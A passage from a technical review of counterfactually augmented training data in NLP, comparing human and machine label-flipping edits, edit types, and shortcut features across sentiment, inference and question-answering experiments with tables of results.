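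Small numbers of counterexamples sometimes lowered accuracy. When Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 sequences (1% of the training data) with only the reliable feature, accuracy on some other kinds of sequence stayed flat or fell. The networks seemed to be switching from one rule about the number 2 to another. Adding more counterexamples improved accuracy on all kinds of sequence.

CAD can supply both kinds of counterexample if people edit in both directions. Rewriting a negative horror review as positive produces a positive review that still contains "horror", and rewriting a positive romance review as negative produces a negative review without "horror". The sexism edits went only from sexist to non-sexist, so they mostly provided examples that had the shortcut but lacked the reliable feature. The results of Jha and colleagues suggest that such edits will reduce false alarms caused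 by the shortcut more than help a classifier recognise sexism in unfamiliar forms. But their networks had no pretraining, and their task had just one shortcut and one reliable feature.

### Edits that also change spurious features

The linear model assumes that edits leave spurious features unchanged. If those features differ systematically between the original and edited versions, they no longer cancel, and *Unlock the Potential* shows that they keep some weight. Editors' phrasing habits could be one cause of such differences.

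Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, analyse a more direct mistake, editing the wrong part of the text. In their example, the label records whether a beer reviewer liked the smell, and the review reads "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." A program that should rewrite the smell sentence sometimes rewrites the taste sentence instead. In a simplified version of their analysis, if a share α of edits make this mistake, the causal sentence keeps 1 − α of its association with the label in the combined dataset, and the spurious sentence keeps α.

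Suppose the causal sentence, about smell, predicts the label 90% of the time and the spurious one, about taste, 85%, where guessing would give 50%. If a fifth of the edits change the wrong sentence, the figures for the original and edited data combined are 82% and 57%, so the causal sentence's lead grows from 5 points to 25. If three fifths of the edits are wrong, the figures are 66% and 71%, and the spurious sentence becomes the better predictor. Plyler and Chi repeat the editing with a program retrained on the combined data each time. In their analysis, mistakes become rarer each round if their rate, α, starts below a threshold and more common if it starts above. Human editors who read the whole text should rarely get near such a threshold.

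Sometimes an edit unavoidably changes a spurious feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) studies reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Editing an answer to make it clearer may also change its length, and the reward model could learn to score length instead. The paper counters this by adding pairs of answers that are matched with an unrelated question and labelled as a tie. Since neither answer addresses the question, the tie label trains the model not to reward a difference in length.

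### Pretraining

The linear model isn't pretrained, so its weights depend entirely on the training set. A pretrained model has already learned about "two" and "three" from a vast range of sentences, and fine-tuning on a few thousand pairs may not erase that. Partial edits might then do less harm than the equations predict, but also less good. Joshi and He cite earlier evidence that larger pretrained models learn better from the few ordinary examples on which a shortcut fails, so they expect such models to gain less from CAD. The equations don't give the size of either effect, so Joshi and He also tested their prediction on RoBERTa by training it on one type of edit at a time.

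## Experiments that vary the type of edit

Joshi and He tested whether a classifier ignores features that editors never change. They sorted human edits by linguistic form, trained RoBERTa on one form at a time and tested it on the others. Some of the drops in performance were large, but they mostly disappeared when the training set contained more ordinary data.

### Six types of edit

The edit types come from rules that Wu and colleagues wrote for Polyjuice. The rules compare the words and grammar of the two versions of a text. The table shows how many training examples of each type Joshi and He found in the edited inference pairs and BoolQ questions.

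| Type | What the editor does | Example | NLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Adds or removes a word like "not" | is fetching → is not fetching | 200 | 683 |
| Quantifier | Changes a number or amount | many children → three children | 344 | 414 |
| Lexical | Swaps a few words for others of the same part of speech | swimming → running | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Insert | Only adds words | the man → the tall man | 1,462 | 536 |
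| Delete | Only removes words | the lazy person → the person | 562 | 44 |
| Resemantic | Replaces a short phrase and keeps the rest of the sentence structure | saw → had just met | 2,760 | 1,866 |

These counts include the original examples, so the 200 negation examples in NLI contain only about 100 edits. Resemantic edits account for 40% of the NLI examples and negation for 3%. In BoolQ, deletions account for less than 1%.

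Wu and colleagues' rules sort edits only roughly. When an editor makes several changes, the rules assign the type of the change that most alters the meaning, as measured by Sentence-BERT. For example, changing "great" to "not great" and "kids" to "children" in the same sentence counts only as negation. The rules also leave many edits unclassified. The six NLI types cover about 3,450 edits, roughly half of those in the training set. In *CORE*, the same rules failed to classify 37% of the edits that GPT-3 made to MNLI pairs, and 49% when GPT-3 also received words from related sentences.

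### Training on one type and testing on another

For inference, Joshi and He used the three edit types with enough examples. Each training set had 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, and the baseline training set had 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs. Each test set also combined originals with edits of a single type. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five random seeds.

| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
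|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4.4 points but lowered it by 7.3 on lexical edits and 14.3 on negation. It also helped with deletions, which makes sense because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Training on lexical edits helped only with lexical edits.

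Training on resemantic edits transferred well to other types of edit, and Joshi and He suggest that this is because the category is broad enough to include many of the changes found in those types. But models trained on resemantic edits were slightly less accurate on resemantic edits than models trained on unedited pairs, so training and testing on the same type of edit doesn't guarantee a gain.

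The negation test has only 80 examples, so the 14-point loss is about 11 examples. Joshi and He also decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on the same type of edit they trained on, which slightly favours the same-type tests.

### How far the losses hold up

Joshi and He ran two more versions of the inference experiment. In one, they averaged the results over five samples of the data to check that a single sample had not distorted them. In the other, they used 7,000 training examples, only 10% of them edits. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with training on unedited pairs.

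| Training edits and test | First run | Five samples | 7,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions, tested on lexical edits | −7.3 | −4.0 | +0.5 |
| Insertions, tested on quantifiers | −8.1 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Insertions, tested on negation | −14.3 | −9.0 | 0.0 |
| Lexical edits, tested on insertions | −6.3 | +2.7 | −0.8 |
| Lexical edits, tested on quantifiers | −4.5 | +3.3 | −0.2 |
| Lexical edits, tested on negation | −3.3 | +2.0 | +0.8 |

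Joshi and He write that most of the trends hold across samples. The advantage on edits of the training type does hold, but the harm to other types is much less consistent. With five samples, lexical and resemantic edits beat the unedited baseline on all six tests, and only insertions still did clear harm. These results differ from the original ones partly because the original baseline sample was unusually good.

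Insertions may be the narrowest of the three types. Adding a detail such as "tall" to a hypothesis often leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, so a model could learn to treat extra words as a sign of the neutral label. Joshi and He did not check whether this happens.

With 7,000 examples, the harm from insertions disappeared too. Joshi and He attribute this to the larger number of ordinary examples, which keep the model from overfitting to one type of edit. A few hundred narrow edits are therefore unlikely to do much harm in a large dataset, but the risk is greater when edits make up much of a small training set.

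The BoolQ experiment resembles the 7,000-example version. When Joshi and He trained RoBERTa only on CAD, it did no better than guessing, so they kept the training set at 9,427 questions and replaced 683 of them with edits of one type.

| Training data | Lexical | Negation | Resemantic | Quantifier | Insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited questions | 65.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| Lexical edits | 77.4 | 64.3 | 80.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
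| Negation edits | 63.2 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| Resemantic edits | 72.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 64.9 |

In this experiment, training on one type of edit mostly improved accuracy on the others. Training on lexical edits raised accuracy on resemantic edits more than training on resemantic edits did. The only losses came from training on negation, which lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on lexical edits and 2.2 on resemantic ones. Accuracy in these cases varied by about two points between seeds, so chance could explain both losses, as well as the small gains on negation from training on the other two types.

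The benefit may be broad partly because the BoolQ editors all worked against a RoBERTa model, so their edits are all hard for RoBERTa, whatever their form.

### More types in a training set of the same size

Joshi and He tested whether using more types of edit helps a model on new text. They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI originals and 700 edits, then measured its accuracy on MNLI. They began with insertions alone and added one type of edit at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy rose as they included more types, and with all six it was higher than after training on 1,400 unedited pairs.

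The gain can't come from extra data, but it may come from which types were added rather than how many. Joshi and He report only one order of adding types, and it starts with insertions, which transferred worst in the earlier tests. Replacing some insertions with resemantic edits might have raised accuracy just as much without the other four types. Averaging over different orders, or comparing several pairs of types with several sets of four, would separate the effect of the number of types from the effect of the choice of types.

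### Why small and large datasets give different results

Joshi and He then increased the size of the training sets. In natural language inference, CAD gave higher MNLI accuracy than unedited pairs below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, accuracy levelled off with CAD but kept rising with unedited pairs, and at full size RoBERTa scored 3.8 points higher with unedited pairs.

These curves reconcile the gain at 1,400 examples with the null result that Huang and colleagues found at 8,300. A small unedited set contains few of the differences that affect the label, and edits add direct examples of some of them. A larger unedited set covers more of these differences, so more edits may repeat what is already there. Wu and colleagues' results fit the later part of the curves. They started with 20,000 original pairs and compared adding 1,574 human edits with adding 1,574 more originals. The model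 trained with the edits scored half a point higher on one half of MNLI and a point lower on the other.

Joshi and He's explanation for the plateau, that the number of edit types stops growing, can't be complete, because there are only six types and even a small sample should contain all of them. For example, a random 1,000 of the sorted NLI edits would include about 30 negations. If a lack of variety causes the plateau, the lack must be within the types, such as in which words editors replace.

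The plateau could also be due to a shortage of originals, which make up only a fifth of the full inference set. In Khashabi and colleagues' fixed-size experiment with questions, having fewer originals mostly made no difference, which is some evidence against this explanation. But neither Joshi and He nor Huang and colleagues ran that comparison for inference.

The BoolQ curve is harder to explain. CAD and unedited questions gave similar results on MultiRC at about 1,000 examples, but adding more CAD then lowered the score. Joshi and He suspect that the model overfitted to the few types of edit in the data. But Khashabi and colleagues, using nearly the same data, found that RoBERTa did better on MultiRC after training on the full edited set than after training on BoolQ. Part of the disagreement could come from Joshi and He's use of F1 rather than accuracy, which they chose because the test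 has unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The test is also small, so the BoolQ curve is weak evidence that more edits do harm.

### Few edit types and few causal features

Joshi and He use edit types as a proxy for causal features, which conflates two explanations for weak gains. One is low edit diversity, meaning that people make the same few forms of change. The other is low feature coverage, meaning that their edits change only some of the features the label depends on. Unlike diversity, coverage depends on the task as well as on how people edit, because a label that depends on only a few features is easier to cover.

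*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* gives an example in which the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher", "paid" with "liked" or "doctor" with "guard" makes the hypothesis neutral. All three are lexical edits, so diversity is low, but together they change who acted, what that person did and to whom.

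Different types of edit can also change the same part of a sentence. One editor might write that the actor did not pay the doctor, another that the actor liked the doctor, and a third that the actor had lunch with the doctor. These are a negation, a lexical edit and a resemantic edit, but they all change the action and keep the same two people.

The linear model predicts that a classifier trained on the second group of edits may ignore who paid whom, however varied the form of those edits. Joshi and He's experiments group edits by form, so they test this prediction only to the extent that each form changes a particular feature. Quantifier edits fit this fairly well because they change a number or amount. But lexical, insert and resemantic edits, which make up 84% of the sorted NLI examples, can each change almost anything in a sentence. When training on insertions lowers accuracy on lexical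 edits, the classifier may have missed the features that lexical edits change, or it may have learned a cue from the insertions themselves, such as length.

If the problem is a lack of diversity, asking workers to vary their phrasing should help, but if it is poor coverage, they need to identify everything in the example that determines the label and change each part in turn, even if they use the same simple word swap each time. Sen and colleagues found that a mixture of edits worked best out of domain for hate speech. They had sorted the edits by what they changed rather than by form, so their result is closer to a test of coverage.

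### Whether coverage explains the gap between tasks

*Unlock the Potential* uses coverage to explain why CAD has done better in sentiment analysis than in inference. Most film-review edits change evaluative words, which should carry over to reviews of other products, whereas in inference a word's effect depends on the other sentence in the pair.

The words that crowdworkers changed fit this idea. Common words in the inference edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected often have no fixed link to a label, unlike "bad" in the film reviews. "Sitting" was among the ten words editors removed most often and the ten they inserted most often, both when they rewrote premises to turn entailment into contradiction and when they did the reverse. A model can learn little from "sitting" except that it has to compare the two sentences.

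A model that handles one relation well may also fail on another. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI and tested it on pairs that share most of their words but are not entailments. The model labelled 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI correctly, but only 56.2% of those from the challenge set HANS, many of which depend on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice.

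Coverage is still only a hypothesis about the gap between the tasks, because Joshi and He did not run their experiments on sentiment data. The closest direct comparison comes from *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021), which used data where people had marked the words that support each label instead of editing them. The researchers, who include Kaushik and Lipton, trained BERT and ELECTRA, another pretrained model, on film reviews and on SNLI pairs labelled as entailment or contradiction. One method ("mark" in the table) trains a model to predict the label and mark the evidence at the same time. The other ("extract") picks out the evidence and then classifies the text from that evidence alone. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and F1 for inference, in percent.

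| Test | BERT, labels only | BERT, mark | BERT, extract | ELECTRA, labels only | ELECTRA, mark | ELECTRA, extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Twitter | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Yelp | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 69.7 | 68.1 | 69.8 | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| MNLI, other genres | 71.5 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 82.1 | 75.7 |

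Having annotators mark evidence improved results on most of the sentiment tests, sometimes by more than ten points, but it did not help on MNLI and clearly hurt ELECTRA there. The annotators changed no text, so the way people edit can't explain this difference between the tasks.

Katakkar and colleagues also found that annotators had marked 21% of the vocabulary at least once for reviews and 80% for inference. This supports the idea that an inference label can depend on almost anything. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because SNLI pairs are short and a marked phrase takes up more of the text than it would in a long review.

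Their data give less support to the idea that evaluative words carry over between products. Of the marked words that also occur in Amazon reviews, only 48% were associated with the same label there, about the rate expected by chance, compared with 65% for Yelp. Yet BERT gained more on Amazon than on Yelp. These figures don't rule the idea out, because many marked words are ordinary words inside a longer phrase, which would pull the percentages towards 50%. Katakkar and colleagues also cite a conflicting result for inference, where using human explanations to guide a model's attention mechanism did improve accuracy on MNLI.

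For sentiment too, human edits seem to miss some useful features or phrasings that more varied machine edits cover. In *CORE*, adding about 1,700 human edits to the IMDb training data gave 75.8% accuracy on Twitter and 88.2% on SST-2. Adding the same number of more varied machine edits gave 78.1% and 90.8%, even though about 41% of them had the wrong label. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, looser machine edits also beat human ones on most out-of-domain sentiment tests.

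The gap between the tasks is also smaller than the early results suggested. In *PairCFR*, the edits changed RoBERTa's accuracy by two points or less on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, and hardly at all on MNLI. A large difference in coverage isn't needed to explain differences this small. A more direct test would be to sort the edits in both tasks by the feature they change, then vary the number of features covered while keeping the form of the edits and the size of the training set fixed.

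## What inspection of edited data and trained models shows

Test scores measure whether edited data helped a classifier, but not which patterns it learned from the edits. Researchers have looked for those patterns by counting words in the edited data, examining the weights of simple models, and training classifiers on only part of each example. They found that the same set of edits can remove some shortcuts and strengthen others.

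### Shortcuts that edits remove

Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear SVM on word counts from film reviews and listed the words with the largest weights. When they trained it on only the original reviews or only the edited ones, the list included many words with no clear connection to sentiment. In the originals, "romantic", "will", "my" and "both" were associated with positive reviews, and "horror", "script", "minutes" and "your" with negative ones. When they trained it on both sets together, these words no longer predicted sentiment.

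They explain that editors never changed such words, so the two versions of each review cancelled out. But editors did change at least one word on the list. "Even" was among the ten words they most often removed when making a review positive, and also among the ten they most often inserted. The removals and insertions may have roughly balanced.

The change in weights greatly improved the SVM's accuracy on edited reviews, from 54.3% after training on 3,400 originals to 87.3% after training on 3,400 originals and edits combined. Its accuracy on original reviews fell only from 85.1% to 83.7%.

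Edits cancel a shortcut only when there are about as many edits as originals. Suppose 80% of the reviews containing "horror" are negative among 19,000 originals, and 20% are negative among 1,700 edits. In the combined data the share is still about 75%, so the word predicts a negative label almost as well as before. A naive Bayes classifier trained on a mixture of this size classified only 48.4% of edited reviews correctly, no better than guessing, though the SVM reached 76.2%.

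For natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues trained a BiLSTM on hypotheses alone, so it could succeed only by using clues in their wording. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Training pairs | Originals | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 originals | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 |
| 8,300 originals | 60.2 | 20.5 | 46.6 |
| 8,300 originals and edits | 44.0 | 25.8 | 43.2 |
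| 6,600 edits | 32.4 | 35.1 | 33.4 |
| Always the most common label | 34.7 | 34.6 | 34.6 |

With training sets of equal size, the edits lowered accuracy on original pairs by 16 points. Most of this drop follows from the dataset's design. Each original pair has four edits, and two of them change only the premise, so the original hypothesis appears three times in the training data, once under each label. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis has to give all three copies the same label, so it gets only one right. It could still memorise the two edited hypotheses, which appear once each, but it would get at most three of every five training examples right.

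The low scores on edited premises have the same cause. Those test pairs keep the original hypothesis but have the other two labels, so whenever the classifier labels an original correctly, it mislabels both edited pairs. The classifier trained on all 500,000 originals therefore does worst on them.

After training on CAD, the classifier still scores nine points higher on original pairs than always guessing the most common label would. Kaushik and colleagues attribute this mainly to the originals in the training set, because accuracy falls by another 11.6 points without them. But in the combined set every original hypothesis appears equally often under all three labels, so those hypotheses contain no usable clue. The clues must come from the edited hypotheses, which suggests that editors left some of the same clues to the label as the original SNLI writers. Removing the originals lowers accuracy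 because each original hypothesis then appears only under the two labels it did not originally have, which trains the classifier to avoid the right answer.

Schmaltz traced the predictions of a BERT-based sentiment classifier back to individual words to see whether the words that counted towards a positive prediction were the ones editors had changed. The score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises wrongly selected words more than missed ones. Selecting words at random scores about 6. On original reviews, the classifier scored 10.5 after training on 3,400 originals, 15.8 when the training data included edits of unrelated reviews, and 20.1 when it included edits paired with their originals.

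Training on edits made the classifier focus more on the words that editors treat as decisive. Pairing seemed to help too, but that advantage disappeared when Schmaltz used 245 reviews to choose a better cutoff for selecting words. The paired and unpaired edited training sets then both scored 32.4, compared with 26.2 for originals alone. The measure counts only the editors' changes as correct, so a classifier loses points for using an evaluative word that the editor left unchanged.

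### Shortcuts that edits strengthen

Joshi and He checked the edited inference pairs for two known shortcuts. Among pairs whose hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "n't", contradictions were already the largest group in the original data, and their share was even higher in CAD. Among pairs in which more than 90% of the words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise, the share of entailments was also higher in CAD.

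The increase for negation must come from the edited hypotheses, because the edited premises spread each original hypothesis evenly over the three labels. To produce it, editors must have a strong habit of using negation to write contradictions. Suppose 100 original hypotheses contain a negation and 60 of them are contradictions. Together with their edited premises, they make 300 examples, of which 100 are contradictions. If 90% of the negated hypotheses that editors write are contradictions, they have to write about 270 negated hypotheses before the overall share of contradictions passes 60% again.

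The rise in word overlap probably has a similar cause. One premise describes a woman crouching on a river bank while washing dishes, and the original hypothesis was that she washes dishes in the river while camping. An editor made the premise entail the hypothesis by deleting "while camping", which left almost only words from the premise. Editors often make a hypothesis neutral by adding a detail that the premise doesn't mention, which lowers the overlap.

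The stronger link with negation fits the losses that Huang et al. and Joshi and He measured in trained models. In Joshi and He's study, CAD lowered RoBERTa's scores by about eight points both on the negation stress test and on ordinary MNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions.

No comparable evidence shows that the stronger link between overlap and entailment did harm. On the HANS pairs that share most of their words but are not entailments, models scored below 10% with either training set, which is too low for a useful comparison. Chen and colleagues used a larger model and more data and found almost no difference on HANS. In *PairCFR*, CAD raised accuracy on the word-overlap stress test, but that test lowers overlap by adding irrelevant words, so it does not measure the effect of misleadingly high overlap.

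### Whether a classifier can recognise an edited text

The balancing argument assumes that a classifier treats original and edited examples alike. If the classifier can tell them apart, it could keep a shortcut for the originals and learn the reverse for the edits. "Horror" would then count as negative in a review that reads like an original and positive in one that reads like an edit. New reviews would mostly read like originals, so the old shortcut would still apply to them.

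Kaushik and colleagues raised this concern themselves, and it is reasonable because BERT could tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. In the invented "horror" example, the word predicts one label correctly 80% of the time in the originals and the opposite label 80% of the time in the edits. A classifier that identified the source with 77.3% accuracy could use the word to predict sentiment correctly about 66% of the time, assuming its mistakes about the source are unrelated to the label.

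A linear model gives each word a single weight, so it can't treat a word as positive in one kind of review and negative in another. The disappearance of "horror" from the SVM's list is therefore weak evidence about BERT, which can make that distinction. Kaushik and colleagues did not test whether BERT did so.

The risk looks smaller for inference, because BERT did little or no better than a classifier that always answers "edited". This doesn't prove that the edits leave no trace. These tests contain two edits for each original, so a classifier can do fairly well without learning to recognise originals. A test with equal numbers of edits and originals would be more informative.

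Schmaltz studied the traces in film reviews more closely, using a classifier trained on the crowdworkers' edits. The classifier identified 78.7% of the originals, and the table shows the percentage of edited reviews it identified. The experts are the researchers who wrote the contrast set.

| Sentiment after editing | Crowdworkers' edits | Experts' edits |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 84.1 | 73.5 |
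| Positive | 77.0 | 80.2 |
| All | 80.5 | 76.8 |

The classifier was not trained on any expert edits, yet it recognised them almost as often as the crowdworkers' edits, so poor English or careless work by crowdworkers is unlikely to be the main cause of the traces. They seem to come from minimal editing itself, which leaves phrases that few people would write from scratch. One expert changed "go and see this film" to "go and avoid this film", and a crowdworker changed "Highly, hugely recommended!" to "Highly, hugely not recommended!"

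Counting words alone would miss much of this. In the validation reviews, "not" occurs 217 times in the originals and 229 times in the edits, and "bad" occurs 64 and 61 times. Yet both words were among the strongest signs of an edited review, so the classifier must have used the words around them. For example, "bad" is common in film reviews, but the phrase "one of the bad classic comedies" is odd.

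### The words editors insert most often

The words that editors most often removed and inserted show how they flipped labels, although common words displace some of the more informative ones. When editors made a review negative, "movie" and "film" were among both the most frequent removals and the most frequent insertions, presumably because editors rewrote phrases containing them. "Bad" was the only clearly negative word among the ten most frequent insertions. When editors made a review positive, at least half of the ten most frequent insertions were positive words such as "great".

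Most frequent insertions in the inference hypotheses, such as "man", "people", "playing" and "wearing", appear whichever label the editor was aiming for, so they reveal little. A few are more specific:

- "No" is on the list only when the target was contradiction.
- "Inside" is there when editors turned entailment into contradiction.
- "Old" is there only when the target was neutral.

An age is an easy detail to add when the premise doesn't mention one, just as "no" is an easy way to deny something.

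*Which* associations are too strong to be chance depends on how often a word occurs. *Competency Problems* uses a standard statistical test. If a word occurs *n* times and a share *p* of those occurrences have a particular label, then with two equally common labels:

*z* = (*p* − 0.5) / √(0.25 / *n*)

A word that appears 100 times, 60 of them in positive reviews, has a *z* of 2, while one that appears 1,000 times, 600 of them in positive reviews, has a *z* of 6.3. Researchers who test tens of thousands of words need a strict threshold of about 5 to avoid false alarms, so only the second word would pass. A mild skew in a common word can therefore be stronger evidence of a pattern than a large skew in a rare one.

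*CORE* applies this test to edited IMDb reviews and finds several words strongly linked to one label in the human edits, and fewer in its own machine edits. However, about 41% of the machine edits have the wrong label, which weakens any link between words and labels and so unintentionally favours the machine edits in this comparison. If the errors were spread evenly, a word that belongs to positive reviews 90% of the time would appear under the positive label only about 57% of the time. A link between "great" and the positive label also isn't necessarily a fault, since the word does bear on sentiment.

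### How an easy edit becomes a pattern

The quickest way to make a minimal edit is often to use a word that works in almost any sentence, such as "not", which can reverse most statements, or "terrible", which can replace most kinds of praise. Each edit is correct on its own, but when hundreds of editors choose the same word, it becomes a clue to the label.

Editing in both directions doesn't prevent this. If one editor inserts "not" to turn entailment into contradiction and another deletes it to turn contradiction into entailment, the version with "not" is a contradiction in both pairs. Words that editors leave alone become balanced across labels, but the words they use to flip the label become more closely tied to it. The same dataset can therefore weaken the clues in the original hypotheses and strengthen the clue from negation. Joshi and He see this as a basic difficulty with the method,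 because editors can change a sentence's meaning only by changing its words.

Language models also make easy edits such as negation. *CORE* reports an experiment in which GPT-3 edited MNLI pairs using the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues had written for crowdworkers. About 1,400 of roughly 9,500 edits were negations. When GPT-3 also received words from related sentences to work into its edits, the number fell to 691 of about 9,300.

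Bowman and colleagues found that when annotators wrote hypotheses by editing a copy of the premise, the link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared and no other strong link replaced it. These annotators started from the same sentence for all three labels, so its existing words could not signal any one label. They were also professionals who received regular feedback, including warnings against systematic patterns. However, annotators from the same pool also received feedback when they wrote hypotheses in empty boxes, and their data had word associations similar to those in MNLI. The editing task therefore probably made most of the difference, although annotators had seen somewhat more feedback by the time they reached it.

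### From a pattern in the data to accuracy on new text

A pattern in the training data matters only if a model learns it, and there is good evidence that models learn even mild ones. *Competency Problems* reports a test in which an ALBERT model fine-tuned on ordinary SNLI pairs received a single word in place of one sentence and nothing in place of the other. The model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when it saw the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than when it saw the 50 least linked. The strongly linked words included ordinary ones like "for", "to" and "near". However, single words are unnatural inputs, and a model may rely on them less when it has two full sentences to compare.

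Ravuru and Srivastava test surface patterns on complete examples. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels, proposes patterns that recur but aren't logically needed for the task, and writes a short program to detect each one. A second model then makes counterfactual edits to test whether each pattern affects a classifier's predictions.

Even proof that relying on negation changes a model's predictions wouldn't show how much accuracy the model would gain or lose on text from another source. That reliance lowers accuracy on pairs chosen because the shortcut fails, but it can raise accuracy on a dataset whose writers had the same habit. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to replace the negated edits with other edits, retrain the model and test it on ordinary MNLI pairs. Joshi and He did not run that comparison, so their audit doesn't show how much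 of RoBERTa's 3.8-point deficit on MNLI came from negation.

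## Attempts to raise the gain with more varied edits and paired training

CAD may help so little on new text because the edits are too narrow or because of how models learn from them. Researchers have tried more varied edits, and they have tried different training methods on the same edits. A larger gain from either change would support the corresponding explanation. A fair test changes one thing at a time, so it needs training sets with the same number of examples and equally accurate labels, as well as a measure of how varied the edits are. Most of the experiments fail at least one of these conditions.

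### Machine edits with human labels

Wu and colleagues built Polyjuice, a program that drafts edits, and trained it on several datasets of paired sentences. A user picks a type of edit, such as negation or deletion, and can blank out a phrase to control where the edit goes (*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, 2022). But Wen and colleagues point out that the user can't choose the label, so people still have to label the results.

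*CORE* includes a size-matched test of these edits on SST-2, the dataset of sentences from film reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Twitter | Yelp | Full IMDb reviews | Experts' IMDb edits | Crowdworkers' IMDb edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 originals | 75.4 | 86.8 | 80.4 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| 4,000 originals, 2,000 Polyjuice edits | 75.9 | 85.5 | 81.1 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
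| 4,000 originals, 2,000 CORE edits | 75.1 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 84.7 |

Polyjuice's edits raised accuracy on edited reviews by five to six points and made little difference on ordinary text, much as human edits do.

The last row uses edits from CORE's own program, which are more varied. Under Wu and colleagues' rules, 4% are negations, compared with 8% for Polyjuice, and 65% fit none of the usual types, compared with 54%. Training on them still gave no better results on Twitter, though scores on Yelp were 1.5 points higher. People labelled Polyjuice's edits but nobody corrected CORE's labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

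### Fewer human labels and missing edit types

In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce the amount of labelling done by people. They used 1,000 Polyjuice edits of SST-2 sentences, of which people labelled only 100. A second model learned from those 100 to predict an edited sentence's label from the original sentence, the original label, the edited sentence and the main classifier's predictions for both sentences. This is easier than judging a sentence from scratch, because the model mostly has to learn how a change, such as inserting "supposed to be", affects the label.

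The second model then labelled the other 900 edits. To choose informative edits, the researchers ran the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and preferred edits on which each run was confident but the runs disagreed with each other.

RoBERTa made about as many errors on held-out edits when trained with these labels as with 1,000 human labels, and raising the human share above 10% brought no significant improvement. The results were similar for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Both comparisons used equal numbers of edits. If a human label costs about 10 cents, as it did for Polyjuice's inference drafts, having people label only 10% of the edits saves about $90 per thousand.

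On new text, RoBERTa's error rate fell from 20.0% to 12.9% on Amazon, from 15.7% to 10.4% on Yelp and from 15.2% to 11.9% on Twitter. The baseline had no extra data. Balashankar and colleagues did not test 1,000 human labels on these datasets, so the evidence that 10% of the labels is enough comes only from edited text. Comparisons among the machine-labelled sets are more informative because each set had 1,000 edits. The Amazon error rate was 20.5% when the main classifier labelled the edits and 17.2% when a second model did. Choosing informative edits lowered it further, to 12.9%, so the choice of edits mattered as much as the labels. The researchers assume the chosen edits were more diverse but did not measure their diversity.

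They also removed one type of edit at a time from the training data and tested RoBERTa on that type. The table gives error rates in percent for the six types that Joshi and He used.

| Type tested | No edits in training | All types in training | All types except this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 19.1 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Quantifier | 18.1 | 1.8 | 13.0 |
| Lexical | 21.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Resemantic | 20.7 | 1.4 | 13.3 |
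| Insert | 17.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Delete | 21.0 | 1.8 | 5.8 |

Edits of other types helped a great deal, but they did not replace the missing type. Performance fell least on insertions and deletions, which fits Joshi and He's finding that training on insertions also helps with deletions. This is good evidence that the mix of edit types matters when models are tested on edited text, but it doesn't settle whether the mix matters on ordinary reviews.

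### Looser rewrites of film reviews

*NeuroCounterfactuals* doesn't require edits to be minimal. Its program first selects words for what a sentence is about, such as "movie" or "plot devices", and leaves out words that express a judgement. A version of GPT-2 trained only on text with the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence, and the program favours sentences that contain the selected words. In one example, a reviewer had to rent a games console and couldn't wait to buy the game for another console. In the rewrite, the reviewer still rents the console but can't recommend the game.

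The looser of the two versions keeps only the first word of the original as a starting point, and the closer one keeps the longest opening that expresses no sentiment. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy with training sets of equal size, averaged over 30 runs. Every set except the one in the first row includes 2,203 edits. The antonym swaps come from an earlier program that finds decisive words and replaces them with their opposites.

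| Source of edits | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | Experts' IMDb edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 86.9 |
| Antonym swaps | 91.0 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 89.4 |
| Looser rewrites | 91.8 | 78.9 | 94.9 | 88.2 |
| Closer rewrites | 91.9 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 90.0 |
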